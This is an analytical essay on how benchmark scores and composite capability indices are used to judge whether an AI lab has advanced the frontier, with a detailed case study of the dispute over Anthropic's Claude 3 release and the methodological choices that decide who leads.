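# Benchmark and composite-index leads as a test of whether an AI lab has advanced the frontier

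## What a benchmark lead is supposed to show

A benchmark lead is the amount by which a new AI model outscores the best earlier model on a test or combination of tests. AI labs advertise these leads when they release a product, and researchers and critics use them to judge whether a lab has advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. This matters because some labs have said or implied that they would not speed up the field, and several recent proposals would limit how fast capabilities grow.

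A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the usual form as a curated selection of questions and answers, and remarks that researchers mostly report the results as if they were capabilities. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, distinguish the two. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon nobody can measure directly. With GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, the task is to answer the problems, the metric is whether the answer matches the correct one exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A high score shows that the model answered these word problems correctly, but concluding that it reasons well is an inference that can fail. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark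 built from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such exams use numbers chosen to be easy to handle, so a good score would not predict how well a model performs on problems with larger ones.

A leaderboard ranks models by score, and its operator adds new models as they come out. A composite index reduces each model's scores on many benchmarks to one number. The research group Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. Epoch estimates how hard the benchmarks are using models that took more than one of them, so two models can receive comparable scores without taking the same tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a simpler index, a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Both indices are simplifications. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*,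 the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that no single number captures what a model can do. They use one because it is simple and because the resulting rankings broadly match what people find when they use the models.

### Why anyone asks who is ahead

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) explains why a lab whose founders worried about the risks of AI would build advanced models. It argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how both change with scale. It also acknowledges that safety research that needs large models might hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's. At the time, Anthropic generally did not publish its work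 on capabilities because, it wrote, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller.

Some people outside Anthropic took this as a promise never to build the best model, though it was not one, and the release of Claude 3 in 2024 set off a dispute about it. Whatever Anthropic promised, a lab that claims to do more good by studying frontier models than harm by speeding up their development should give some account of how far it is advancing the frontier, because its claim depends on that.

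Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, that a responsible lab can pull the rest of the industry toward better safety practice, and that it has more influence when it leads. But he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe one way this can happen in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They point out that companies further back can distill a stronger model, meaning that they train their own on its outputs, and can steal its algorithms. They reason that slowing the American labs would therefore slow the Chinese ones too.

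A lab that takes the lead has not changed very much if a rival was going to reach the same level a few months later anyway. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 units a year, which puts the leading labs a few months apart. The record since 2023 is consistent with this. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year, and the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

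Even a lead of a few months can matter, because labs take turns leading. If each lead prompts the next release, the months add up, and four three-month leads make a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs spent that time on alignment.

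The question has also come to matter beyond any one lab. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks tools for pacing automated AI development and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Lifland and colleagues take "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are created, and they suggest measuring that level with a unified metric such as the ECI. Under such a rule, someone would have to use an index to judge whether the frontier had advanced, and act on that judgment.

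### Frontier, advance, lead and parity

The frontier is the highest level of capability reached by any AI model in a stated comparison set at a stated date. Write $c(m)$ for the capability of model $m$, and $S_t$ for the models in the set that exist at date $t$. Then

$$F(S_t) = \max_{m \in S_t} c(m)$$

A new model $n$ advances the frontier if it raises that maximum, that is, if $c(n) > F(S_t)$, where $t$ is the moment before $n$ arrives. Because the frontier is a maximum, most new models do not move it. A lab can improve greatly on its own previous model without advancing the frontier if a rival's model is still better.

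The answer also depends on which models are compared. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on its index with 60 points, but the model was unavailable at the time. The highest-scoring available model was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If another lab had released a model that week with a score of 58, it would have advanced the frontier of available models but not of all models.

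Testers can't observe $c(m)$ directly, so they estimate it with scores. A lead is the new model's score minus that of the best earlier model in the set, so it is evidence of an advance, and sometimes poor evidence. Epoch AI's ECI figures from around the same time put GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, at 161.29 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 161.00. Both have uncertainty ranges of about 158 to 170. By these scores, Fable 5 narrowly failed to advance the frontier, although it led the next model by four points on Artificial Analysis' index. The ECI frontier has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 0.29-point gap equals about a week of progress at that rate, which is too little to judge whether Fable 5 advanced the frontier.

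Parity is the claim that two models differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. This is stronger than saying that no difference turned up. A ten-question quiz will turn up no difference between most pairs of good models because it has too few questions to detect one. Establishing parity requires choosing a margin, say three index points, and then showing that the true difference is probably smaller. Epoch AI's figures give no good reason to rank GPT-5.5 Pro above or below Fable 5. But the ranges are more than ten points wide, so a lab could not cite them alone as proof that the two models are within three points of each other.

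### What "state of the art" can mean

A lab that calls its model "state of the art" in a press release may be making any of four claims. The model may be first on one benchmark. It may be the most capable overall among the models it competes with. It may be more capable than any earlier model, including those that other labs have built but not released. Or it may surpass all of them by a margin that matters, such as one large enough to change what people can do with AI or how fast rivals move. The table below uses invented scores out of 100 to show how much these claims differ.

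| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Science | Office work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 72 | 60 | 66 | 58 | 64 |
| Best rival on sale | 70 | 68 | 70 | 64 | 68 |
| Rival's unreleased model | 75 | 74 | 76 | 71 | 74 |

The new model's maker can truthfully say that it is first in coding among models on sale. It is not the most capable overall, since its average is four points below the rival's. That average weights the four tests equally, and the new model would rank first only if coding made up more than three-quarters of the weight. It has no lead of any size over the earlier models as a group, because the unreleased model beats it on every test, including coding.

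If the new model's office-work score rose from 58 to 78, its average would be 69, making it the most capable model on sale by one point. The unreleased model would still be ahead at 74. Excluding the unreleased model because outsiders cannot test it would put the new model ahead of every other model in the comparison. The table cannot show whether a one-point lead matters.

The claims also cannot be ranked so that each implies the ones below it. A model can come second on all four tests, behind a different specialist model each time, and still have the highest average. Its maker could accurately say that it leads on no benchmark, even though it raised the highest average score. Someone who checks a promise of restraint by looking for first places on individual benchmarks would miss this.

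Ho and colleagues found what they call weak evidence that labs optimize for different things. They compared models' actual scores with the scores their overall capability would predict. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If labs do specialize, any lab near the front can expect to lead on some benchmark. It is also often hard to tell from the research literature whether a lead is solid or due to luck. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

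### Two errors, and who gains from them

Someone judging a benchmark lead can mistake noise for an advance, or a real advance for parity. Requiring a bigger lead makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, and only better measurement reduces both.

When people mistake noise for an advance, the error helps the lab's sales department and any critic who wants to show that the lab broke its promise. It hurts a lab that has committed to act differently when it is ahead, since that lab may hold back a model for no reason. Mistaking a real advance for parity helps a lab that has a promise to keep, as well as a follower that wants customers to think it has caught up. Everyone who relied on the promise loses, because the frontier has moved without triggering any safeguard.

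Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes one commitment to delay AI development depend on whether the company has a significant lead. The commitment applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model able to replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Clear evidence is required to start the delay, but it can end once Anthropic itself no longer believes it has such a lead. The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but a finding of parity would release it from this commitment.

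The same lab may want to tell customers that its model is first in coding and tell regulators that the model is level with its rivals overall. In the invented table above, a single row of scores would support the first claim and most of the second.

### The order of the judgement

The questions to ask about a benchmark lead have a natural order, because a bad answer to an early one undermines the later ones. The first is which models are being compared, at what date, and whether unreleased ones are included. The second is which benchmarks the index uses and how it weights them, since a different choice can change who leads. The third is how far the scores might have moved by chance. The fourth is whether the benchmark has room at the top, because two models that both score near the maximum look equal however much their abilities differ. The fifth is which scores the lab published and which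 it left out. The sixth is how much effort went into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools or more computation. Too little effort on a rival inflates the lead, and too little on the new model hides one. The seventh is whether the lead is large enough to matter. The last is what incentives the lab had, because a lab that knows a promise depends on a score has reason to influence all the earlier answers.

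## How the same Claude 3 scores produced opposite verdicts

Anthropic released Claude 3 on March 4, 2024, in three sizes, the largest being Opus. In the launch announcement, reprinted by AIwire (2024), Anthropic said Opus outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". People who had expected Anthropic to stay behind the frontier began to argue about whether it had broken a promise. Some thought the scores proved that it had, while others judged from the same scores that Opus was roughly level with a model OpenAI had released four months earlier.

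### What Anthropic had said

Critics mostly quoted the line from *Core views on AI safety* about not wishing to advance the rate of capabilities progress. That line explained a publishing policy and set no rule about which models Anthropic would train or sell. The same document did announce plans to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if Anthropic could meet safety standards. The first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, took this approach. Under it, Anthropic ignored other companies' language models when judging the risk from its own, so that it could not use a reckless rival as an excuse. A lab could fully comply with that policy and still release the best model in the world if its safeguards were good enough.

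Amodei's public remarks were looser. In a podcast interview he said that labs shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than everyone else's, and that safety work needed models reasonably close to the state of the art. A lab slightly behind the leader would meet that standard, and arguably so would one slightly ahead. Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude had also encouraged people to expect restraint. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei later said that the company had delayed for fear of starting an arms race, and that the decision was "very commercially expensive".

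The more specific claims came from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern reported a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell access only to second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. The first two generations of Claude fitted this account, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Other people remembered Anthropic employees saying that the company would not advance the state of the art.

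But one Anthropic researcher recalled looking into the company's strategy before joining and never getting the impression that it ruled out advancing the state of the art. In a leaked pitch to investors, the company predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern saw no direct contradiction even in the pitch, because a lab can build a leading model without releasing it.

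No one has pointed to a firm public commitment by Anthropic not to advance the frontier. Some employees later described the idea as a strategic priority of the early years rather than a policy. Amodei's private statements are known only from other people's recollections, which agree fairly well on the general idea but leave undefined what it means to "meaningfully" advance the frontier.

### The scores

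*The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical document, or model card, that Anthropic published with the release, compares Opus with GPT-4 mostly using the scores OpenAI first reported in March 2023. By March 2024, OpenAI had replaced that model with newer versions called GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher scores for a newer version, but it left those scores out of the table.

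The table below adds them. The November 2023 version appears twice because two companies tested it. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports one set of results, and OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and scores, reports the other. The last two columns also come from OpenAI. All figures are percentages except those for DROP, which gives partial credit on a 100-point scale.

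| Benchmark | Claude 3 Opus | Original GPT-4 | Turbo, Nov. 2023 (Microsoft) | Turbo, Nov. 2023 (OpenAI) | Turbo, Jan. 2024 | Turbo, Apr. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 86.8 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4 | 35.7 | – | 42.5 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| MATH (mathematical problem solving) | 60.1 | 42.5 | 68.4 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
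| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 84.9 | 67.0 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| MGSM (school math in several languages) | 90.7 | 74.5 | – | 87.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 83.1 | 80.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 81.5 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K (school math word problems) | 95.0 | 92.0 | 95.3 | – | – | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 86.8 | 83.1 | 89.0 | – | – | – |

Opus leads the original GPT-4 on all eight rows. Against Microsoft's figures for the November version, it trails on five of the six rows where both have a score and leads by 0.4 points on the other, MMLU. That lead depends on the prompt, since Microsoft raised GPT-4's MMLU score to 90.1 with a more elaborate method that asked the model each question many times and combined the answers.

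Opus does better against OpenAI's own figures than against Microsoft's, leading the November and January versions on four of six rows each. On HumanEval, Opus's score falls between OpenAI's and Microsoft's results for the November version, so specifying the rival's version doesn't settle who leads. The testing method also matters, and these columns mix methods. Some scores come from models that saw worked examples first, and others from models that saw only the question.

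OpenAI also ran Opus through its own tests. The software index Ecosyste.ms preserved an April 2024 copy of the *simple-evals* page with the results. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question), Opus scored 84.1 on MMLU and 79.0 on DROP, both lower than Anthropic had reported, and 63.2 on MATH, which was higher. On these results, Opus and the November version each lead on three of the six tests. This doesn't settle the ranking either, because OpenAI was a competitor and described its experiments on Claude as limited, but at least one tester gave both models the same questions in much the same way.

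GPQA was the best evidence that Opus had advanced the frontier. Opus led the GPT-4 result in Anthropic's table by 14.7 points. That result came from a June 2023 update of GPT-4, and Opus led the November version by about 8 points. Anthropic found that GPQA scores varied widely from run to run, so it averaged ten runs. In April, a month after the launch, OpenAI's next version of GPT-4 came within about a point of Opus.

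The exam results in the model card attracted less attention. The original GPT-4 beat Opus on the American law school admission test, by 163 to 161, and on the verbal and quantitative parts of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. Opus did better on the bar exam, scoring 85% to GPT-4's 75.7%. Someone who cared mainly about admissions tests could have concluded that Anthropic had not caught up with a year-old model.

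### What people concluded

Critics who thought Anthropic had broken its word could cite the company's own announcement. They argued that if Opus outperformed its peers, Anthropic had pushed the frontier after implying that it wouldn't, and if it didn't, the announcement was misleading. This argument is weaker than it sounds because its two halves can refer to different rivals. Opus outscored the GPT-4 in Anthropic's table, but it could have been only about as capable as GPT-4 Turbo. Still, readers had to find a footnote to learn that a stronger GPT-4 existed, and the phrase about leading the frontier encouraged them to assume that Opus beat that version too.

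Some critics argued that the exact size of the lead didn't matter much. If customers merely believed that Opus was slightly better, some would switch from ChatGPT, and OpenAI might hurry its next model in response. This is a reasonable worry about racing between labs, but benchmark scores are at best indirect evidence of how a release affects competitors. A slightly weaker model at a much lower price could also have taken customers from OpenAI.

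People who saw parity relied largely on Microsoft's figures, which were available at launch, while OpenAI's collection appeared only in April. In Microsoft's figures, GPT-4 Turbo won nearly everywhere that both models had a score, so they concluded that Opus had not substantially advanced the frontier, with GPQA as a possible exception. OpenAI's later figures weaken the claim that GPT-4 Turbo won nearly everywhere, but the conclusion remains plausible. They don't establish parity in the strict sense, because nobody had said in advance how small a gap would count as parity. GPQA was also hard to dismiss, because it was new and difficult and both models had plenty of room to improve on it, whereas they were already close to the maximum on GSM8K.

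Other people trusted their own experience over the published scores. One researcher who had argued for parity used Opus in place of GPT-4 for a day and found it noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning, although GPT-4 Turbo had higher published scores in both areas. The researcher now thought Opus had advanced the frontier a little, but still not substantially. Another user reported that Opus repeatedly invented the contents of technical papers. A third tested the models on 267 word-grouping puzzles from *The New York Times*, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. These reports disagree because people used the models for different things, and none is strong evidence about overall capability.

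A broader measure came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Opus took first place in late March. Willison (2024) wrote in *27th March 2024*, a post on his software blog, that the best available models came from a company other than OpenAI for the first time, and that everyone else had taken a year to catch up with GPT-4. The votes reflect what people like in an answer as well as how capable the model is. Opus also reached first place more than three weeks after its launch, too late to inform a launch-day verdict.

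Others thought the scores were irrelevant because Anthropic had never promised restraint. In their view, critics had combined one remark about the company's wishes with some private impressions and treated the result as a promise, and outsiders shouldn't make plans as if a company's wishes were commitments. The critics replied that too many people had formed the same impression, over several years and from different conversations, for wishful thinking to explain it. They added that Anthropic had benefited from this impression when it sought money and staff, and so had a duty to correct it. The public record supports the claim that Anthropic made no formal promise, but it doesn't show that expecting restraint was unreasonable.

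*Anthropic AI made the right call* accepts that Opus was better than GPT-4 in some ways but defends its release on different grounds. It argues that a company whose model is clearly the best can charge high prices in a large market, which attracts investors. If several companies have comparable models, investors can't tell who will win, so they split their money, and competition limits what any one company can charge. Skeptics doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money. The argument is also a better case for matching OpenAI than for overtaking it, because it depends on several companies having comparable models.

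### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The dispute resumed in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the middle size of a new generation. Anthropic said a larger model would follow later that year. OpenAI's newest model was then GPT-4o, released in May. OpenAI lists scores for both models on six of the benchmarks above, using Anthropic's reported figures for Sonnet. Sonnet led on five. It scored 59.4 to GPT-4o's 49.9 on GPQA and led by between 1 and 3.4 points on the other four, but trailed by 5.5 points on MATH.

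People could no longer dismiss the lead by saying the rival model was outdated, but they still disagreed about what the scores meant. Some thought Anthropic might be honoring a private understanding of "not meaningfully advancing the frontier", since Sonnet was a small step compared with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Others replied that the company deserved no credit for a definition it had never published.

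One participant had asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to this participant, the company said no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. If this account is accurate, Anthropic rejected both the parity argument that outsiders had made on its behalf and the idea that it was obliged to stay level.

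By late 2026, Anthropic's models were among the strongest available, alongside OpenAI's and Google's. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in June the company gave the public access to Claude Fable 5, part of a class of models it had at first considered too dangerous to release.

### Questions without an agreed rule

Neither side in 2024 could appeal to an accepted answer to any of these questions:

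- Should a new model face the version of a rival that has the best-known published scores, the newest version on sale, or one that the rival has announced but not released?
- When two testers get different scores for the same model, whose result counts, and how much effort may each put into the prompts?
- Can a large lead on one difficult benchmark outweigh small deficits on several others?
- Do users' votes and working experience count as evidence, and if so, how long after a release should the judgment wait for them?
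- How large must a lead be before it "meaningfully" advances the frontier?
- Does a promise of restraint cover training a model, or only releasing it?
- Who can make such a promise on a company's behalf, and who decides whether the company has kept it?

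## Choosing the rival models, the date and the benchmarks

Much of the argument over Claude 3 was about which version of GPT-4 to compare it with and which tests to count. When two models are close, these choices can determine which one is judged to be ahead, before anyone considers the size of the lead.

### Which rivals count

The narrowest comparison set contains only models that anyone can use. Outsiders can run these models and check one another's results. The set is also relevant to the worry about labs racing each other, because customers can only switch to a model they can buy. But it leaves out models that aren't publicly available, so a lab could take first place simply because a more cautious rival had held back a better model.

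Some models are available only to selected users. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and published a system card, which reports the model's test results. Most outsiders could read the scores but could not reproduce them. Later that year, Google also limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users.

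Anthropic complicated the comparison by releasing one model in two forms. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Fable could therefore score lower than Mythos on a cybersecurity test solely because of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the announcement of a later version, gives Fable's scores with the safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. Those are the right scores for judging what customers can do with the model, but the Mythos scores are a better measure of what capability exists.

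The widest set includes models that labs have built but not released. In principle this is the right set for a promise not to build anything beyond the frontier, but outsiders know only what labs choose to publish about these models. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as an unreleased system published in May 2026, but has no ECI score for it. Epoch scores a model only when it has results from at least four benchmarks. Counting unreleased models also lets a lab that has taken the lead excuse itself by suggesting that a rival has something better in-house, which nobody outside can disprove.

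A judge can give two verdicts on whether a new model advanced the frontier. The first compares it with every model the public could use. The second also includes limited-access and unreleased models with published scores, with the judge noting who ran the tests. Models known only from rumor are left out of both, so the true frontier may be higher than either comparison shows. The public comparison should be used to check a lab's promise about releasing models, and the wider one to check a promise about building them. Both should include the lab's own earlier models, since a lab that already leads advances the frontier only if its new model beats its previous best.

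### Which date counts

The date a model finished training is closest to when its capability first existed. But labs seldom publish that date, and they often keep adjusting a model afterward. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the system card, Anthropic deployed an early version of that model internally on February 24, 2026, but outsiders could not have used this date until Anthropic disclosed it.

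Announcement dates are public, but an announcement can come months before anyone can test the model. Epoch's table lists December 20, 2024, as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and April 16, 2025, as its release date. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet between those dates, in February. Sonnet's ECI score is 141.8 and o3's is 147.1, so Sonnet was more than five points behind the frontier if announced models count. If only released models count, Sonnet's rivals were weaker models, such as o3-mini at 141.4. The o3 score also comes from the version released in April, which may differ from the one OpenAI announced.

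Publication dates can also mislead when a model has several versions. Epoch gives the November 2024 version of GPT-4o a publication date in May 2024, when OpenAI announced the first version. Someone who sorted the table by publication date would credit OpenAI with the later version's abilities six months early.

The release date is the best default because outsiders can check what the model does from then on, but a model's rank can still depend heavily on timing. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model scored 57 and entered the index in third place, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. OpenAI had launched Sol about a week earlier. If Moonshot had launched first, Kimi K3 would have entered in second place. If it had launched in June, while Fable 5 was unavailable,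 Kimi K3 would have ranked first among available models, one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

Kimi K3 would have been equally capable in all three cases. The verdict changes, as it should, because an advance is measured against what already exists. A lab that waits for a rival to go first hasn't advanced the public frontier, and some people thought Anthropic had promised roughly this restraint. The judge needs to use the same kind of date for both labs, because comparing one lab's announcement with another's release can give either a lead of several months. If a rival launches a week later, the verdict stays the same, but the short gap is a good reason to think the advance made little difference.

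### What a benchmark can detect

A benchmark separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. If the questions are far too hard, weak and very weak models both score near zero, and if they are far too easy, good and excellent models both score near the maximum.

An S-shaped curve describes this relationship fairly well. Write $s$ for a model's expected score as a fraction of the maximum, $c$ for its capability, $d$ for the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ for the steepness of the curve. Then

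$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c-d)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. At a score of $s$, the slope of the curve is $a\,s(1-s)$, which is greatest at 50% and shrinks toward both ends. If $a$ is 0.1, one more point of capability adds about 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50%, but less than half a percentage point to a score of 95%. If chance can move either score by two percentage points, the first score determines the model's capability to within about 0.8 points and the second to within only about 4. The difference in precision is usually smaller than this, because chance moves scores less near the ends, but a score in the middle is still more informative.

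A benchmark designer has to choose between precision and range. If a test has 500 questions of about the same difficulty, it can detect small differences between models at that level but almost none between models that are much stronger or weaker. Varying the difficulty makes the test useful for more models but leaves fewer questions suited to each. Epoch AI, which fits a logistic curve to each benchmark's results, notes that benchmarks with steep curves are likely to saturate quickly, while those with shallower curves can separate models over a wider range.

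This is why the gap on GPQA was better evidence about Claude 3 than the near-tie on GSM8K. But even a good benchmark stops being informative once the best models saturate it. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the hardest part of GPQA for this reason when it updated its index on September 4.

### Whether the score tracks the ability

A benchmark can be sensitive and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score tracks the ability that the benchmark is named for. If a reasoning test gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format, the score depends partly on how well the model follows formatting rules, and a model could take the lead by getting better at those. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required output formats that can themselves be difficult for models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that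 their benchmark was valid, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity, and they check it partly by comparing tests with one another. Scores on a coding test should agree closely with scores on other coding tests and less closely with scores on tests of something else. If they agree equally well with both, the test may be measuring a general ability or how new the model is.

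Epoch AI made a comparison of this kind with 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair it calculated the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Epoch then sorted the benchmarks by hand into math, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. (Epoch's description of its method counts 15 benchmarks and gives the last two figures in reverse order, apparently by mistake.)

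The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is in the expected direction but small. A model's rank on one coding benchmark predicts its rank on a math benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

### Why agreement can hide a change of leader

Epoch treats the high correlations as a reason to measure capability with a single number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) supports this approach. It found that one underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. If most benchmarks reflect the same general ability, the choice of tests matters little when one model is far ahead. For example, almost any sensible list would have shown that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.

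Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones, though. Epoch AI's results for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch says this helps explain high correlations even between benchmarks on which current models differ.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure the effect of model age using twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. The analysis mainly used 96 model configurations (models at a given reasoning or effort setting) that had scores on all twelve. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and it closely tracked release date. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the share fell to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, and newer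 models really are better, so the adjustment also removes some true progress. Similarly, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average rank correlation between the parts of one reasoning benchmark fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after an adjustment for model size.

Disputes about who leads usually concern models released within a few months of each other, often of similar size. The overall correlation between benchmarks therefore overstates how consistently they will rank these models.

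Even a very high correlation can hide a change at the top. Suppose that two benchmarks rank ten models identically, except that the best two trade places. With $n$ models, and $d_i$ for the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, the Spearman correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{10\times 99}\approx 0.99$$

The two benchmarks agree almost perfectly overall but disagree about which model leads. Benchmarks with correlations around 0.7 or 0.8 can disagree far more.

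Some of the disagreement may follow a pattern. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, examined what remains after removing general capability. Epoch used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the most similar cases. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The first component captured about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark that contributed much to it, as a measure of general capability should.

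The second component favored tests of agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work. It gave negative weight to vision tests and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, which is how it got the name "Claudiness". Epoch called the component only borderline significant, and the estimated scores are another reason for caution. But it suggests that choosing mostly agent tests would have favored Anthropic and choosing hard math would have favored OpenAI.

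Epoch offers two explanations for why scores mostly rise together. One deep ability may improve everything, or there may be many separate abilities that rise together only because labs work to improve all of them. A lead on a modest list of tests should carry over to untested tasks if the first explanation is right, but may not if the second is. Epoch took the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without becoming exceptional at advanced math.

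Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 9 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its index, with 53 points each, but the two models led on different tests. Astra scored 59.1% to Fable's 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests complex work through a computer's command line, and also led on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, and on SciCode, a scientific coding test. OpenAI's lead on two tests of agents was a change from the 2025 pattern, so a judge can't assume that each lab will keep the same strengths.

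The tie depended on which benchmarks were in the index. Five days earlier, Fable had been ahead of Astra on the previous version. Artificial Analysis then switched to a harder version of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. These two tests made up only 15% of the index, and Astra led on both. Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the change, since it wanted harder, more realistic tasks and more questions that labs couldn't see in advance. Still, a lab that had to stay behind the leader to keep a promise could have drawn level without changing its model.

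### Fixing the list in advance

The rule is to publish the list of benchmarks before the new model has any scores, and not to change it afterwards. If the lab helps write the list, publishing it just before the announcement is too late, because the lab's staff will have been testing the model for weeks or months. The lab should agree to the list before training starts or leave the choice to someone who hasn't seen any results.

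The list of benchmarks should start from the ability in question. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for different professions, and AutomationBench-AA makes up 35% of the one for strategy and operations but only 5% of the one for law. Someone worried about AI speeding up AI research should give more weight to coding and research tests than either index does. For each ability, the judge can look for at least two benchmarks on which the best existing models score in the middle, perhaps between 20% and 70%. Those scores are already public, and this range leaves the new model room to do better.

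Zhu's study is a good model for the procedure. Zhu decided in advance to keep any benchmark with scores for at least 60 models, and any model with scores on at least eight of the 13 benchmarks that passed. Zhu then checked these limits using only the number of scores, not their values. Zhu had also set a minimum of 15 percentage points for how much adjusting for release date should reduce the largest factor's share. The reduction was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the threshold had not been met.

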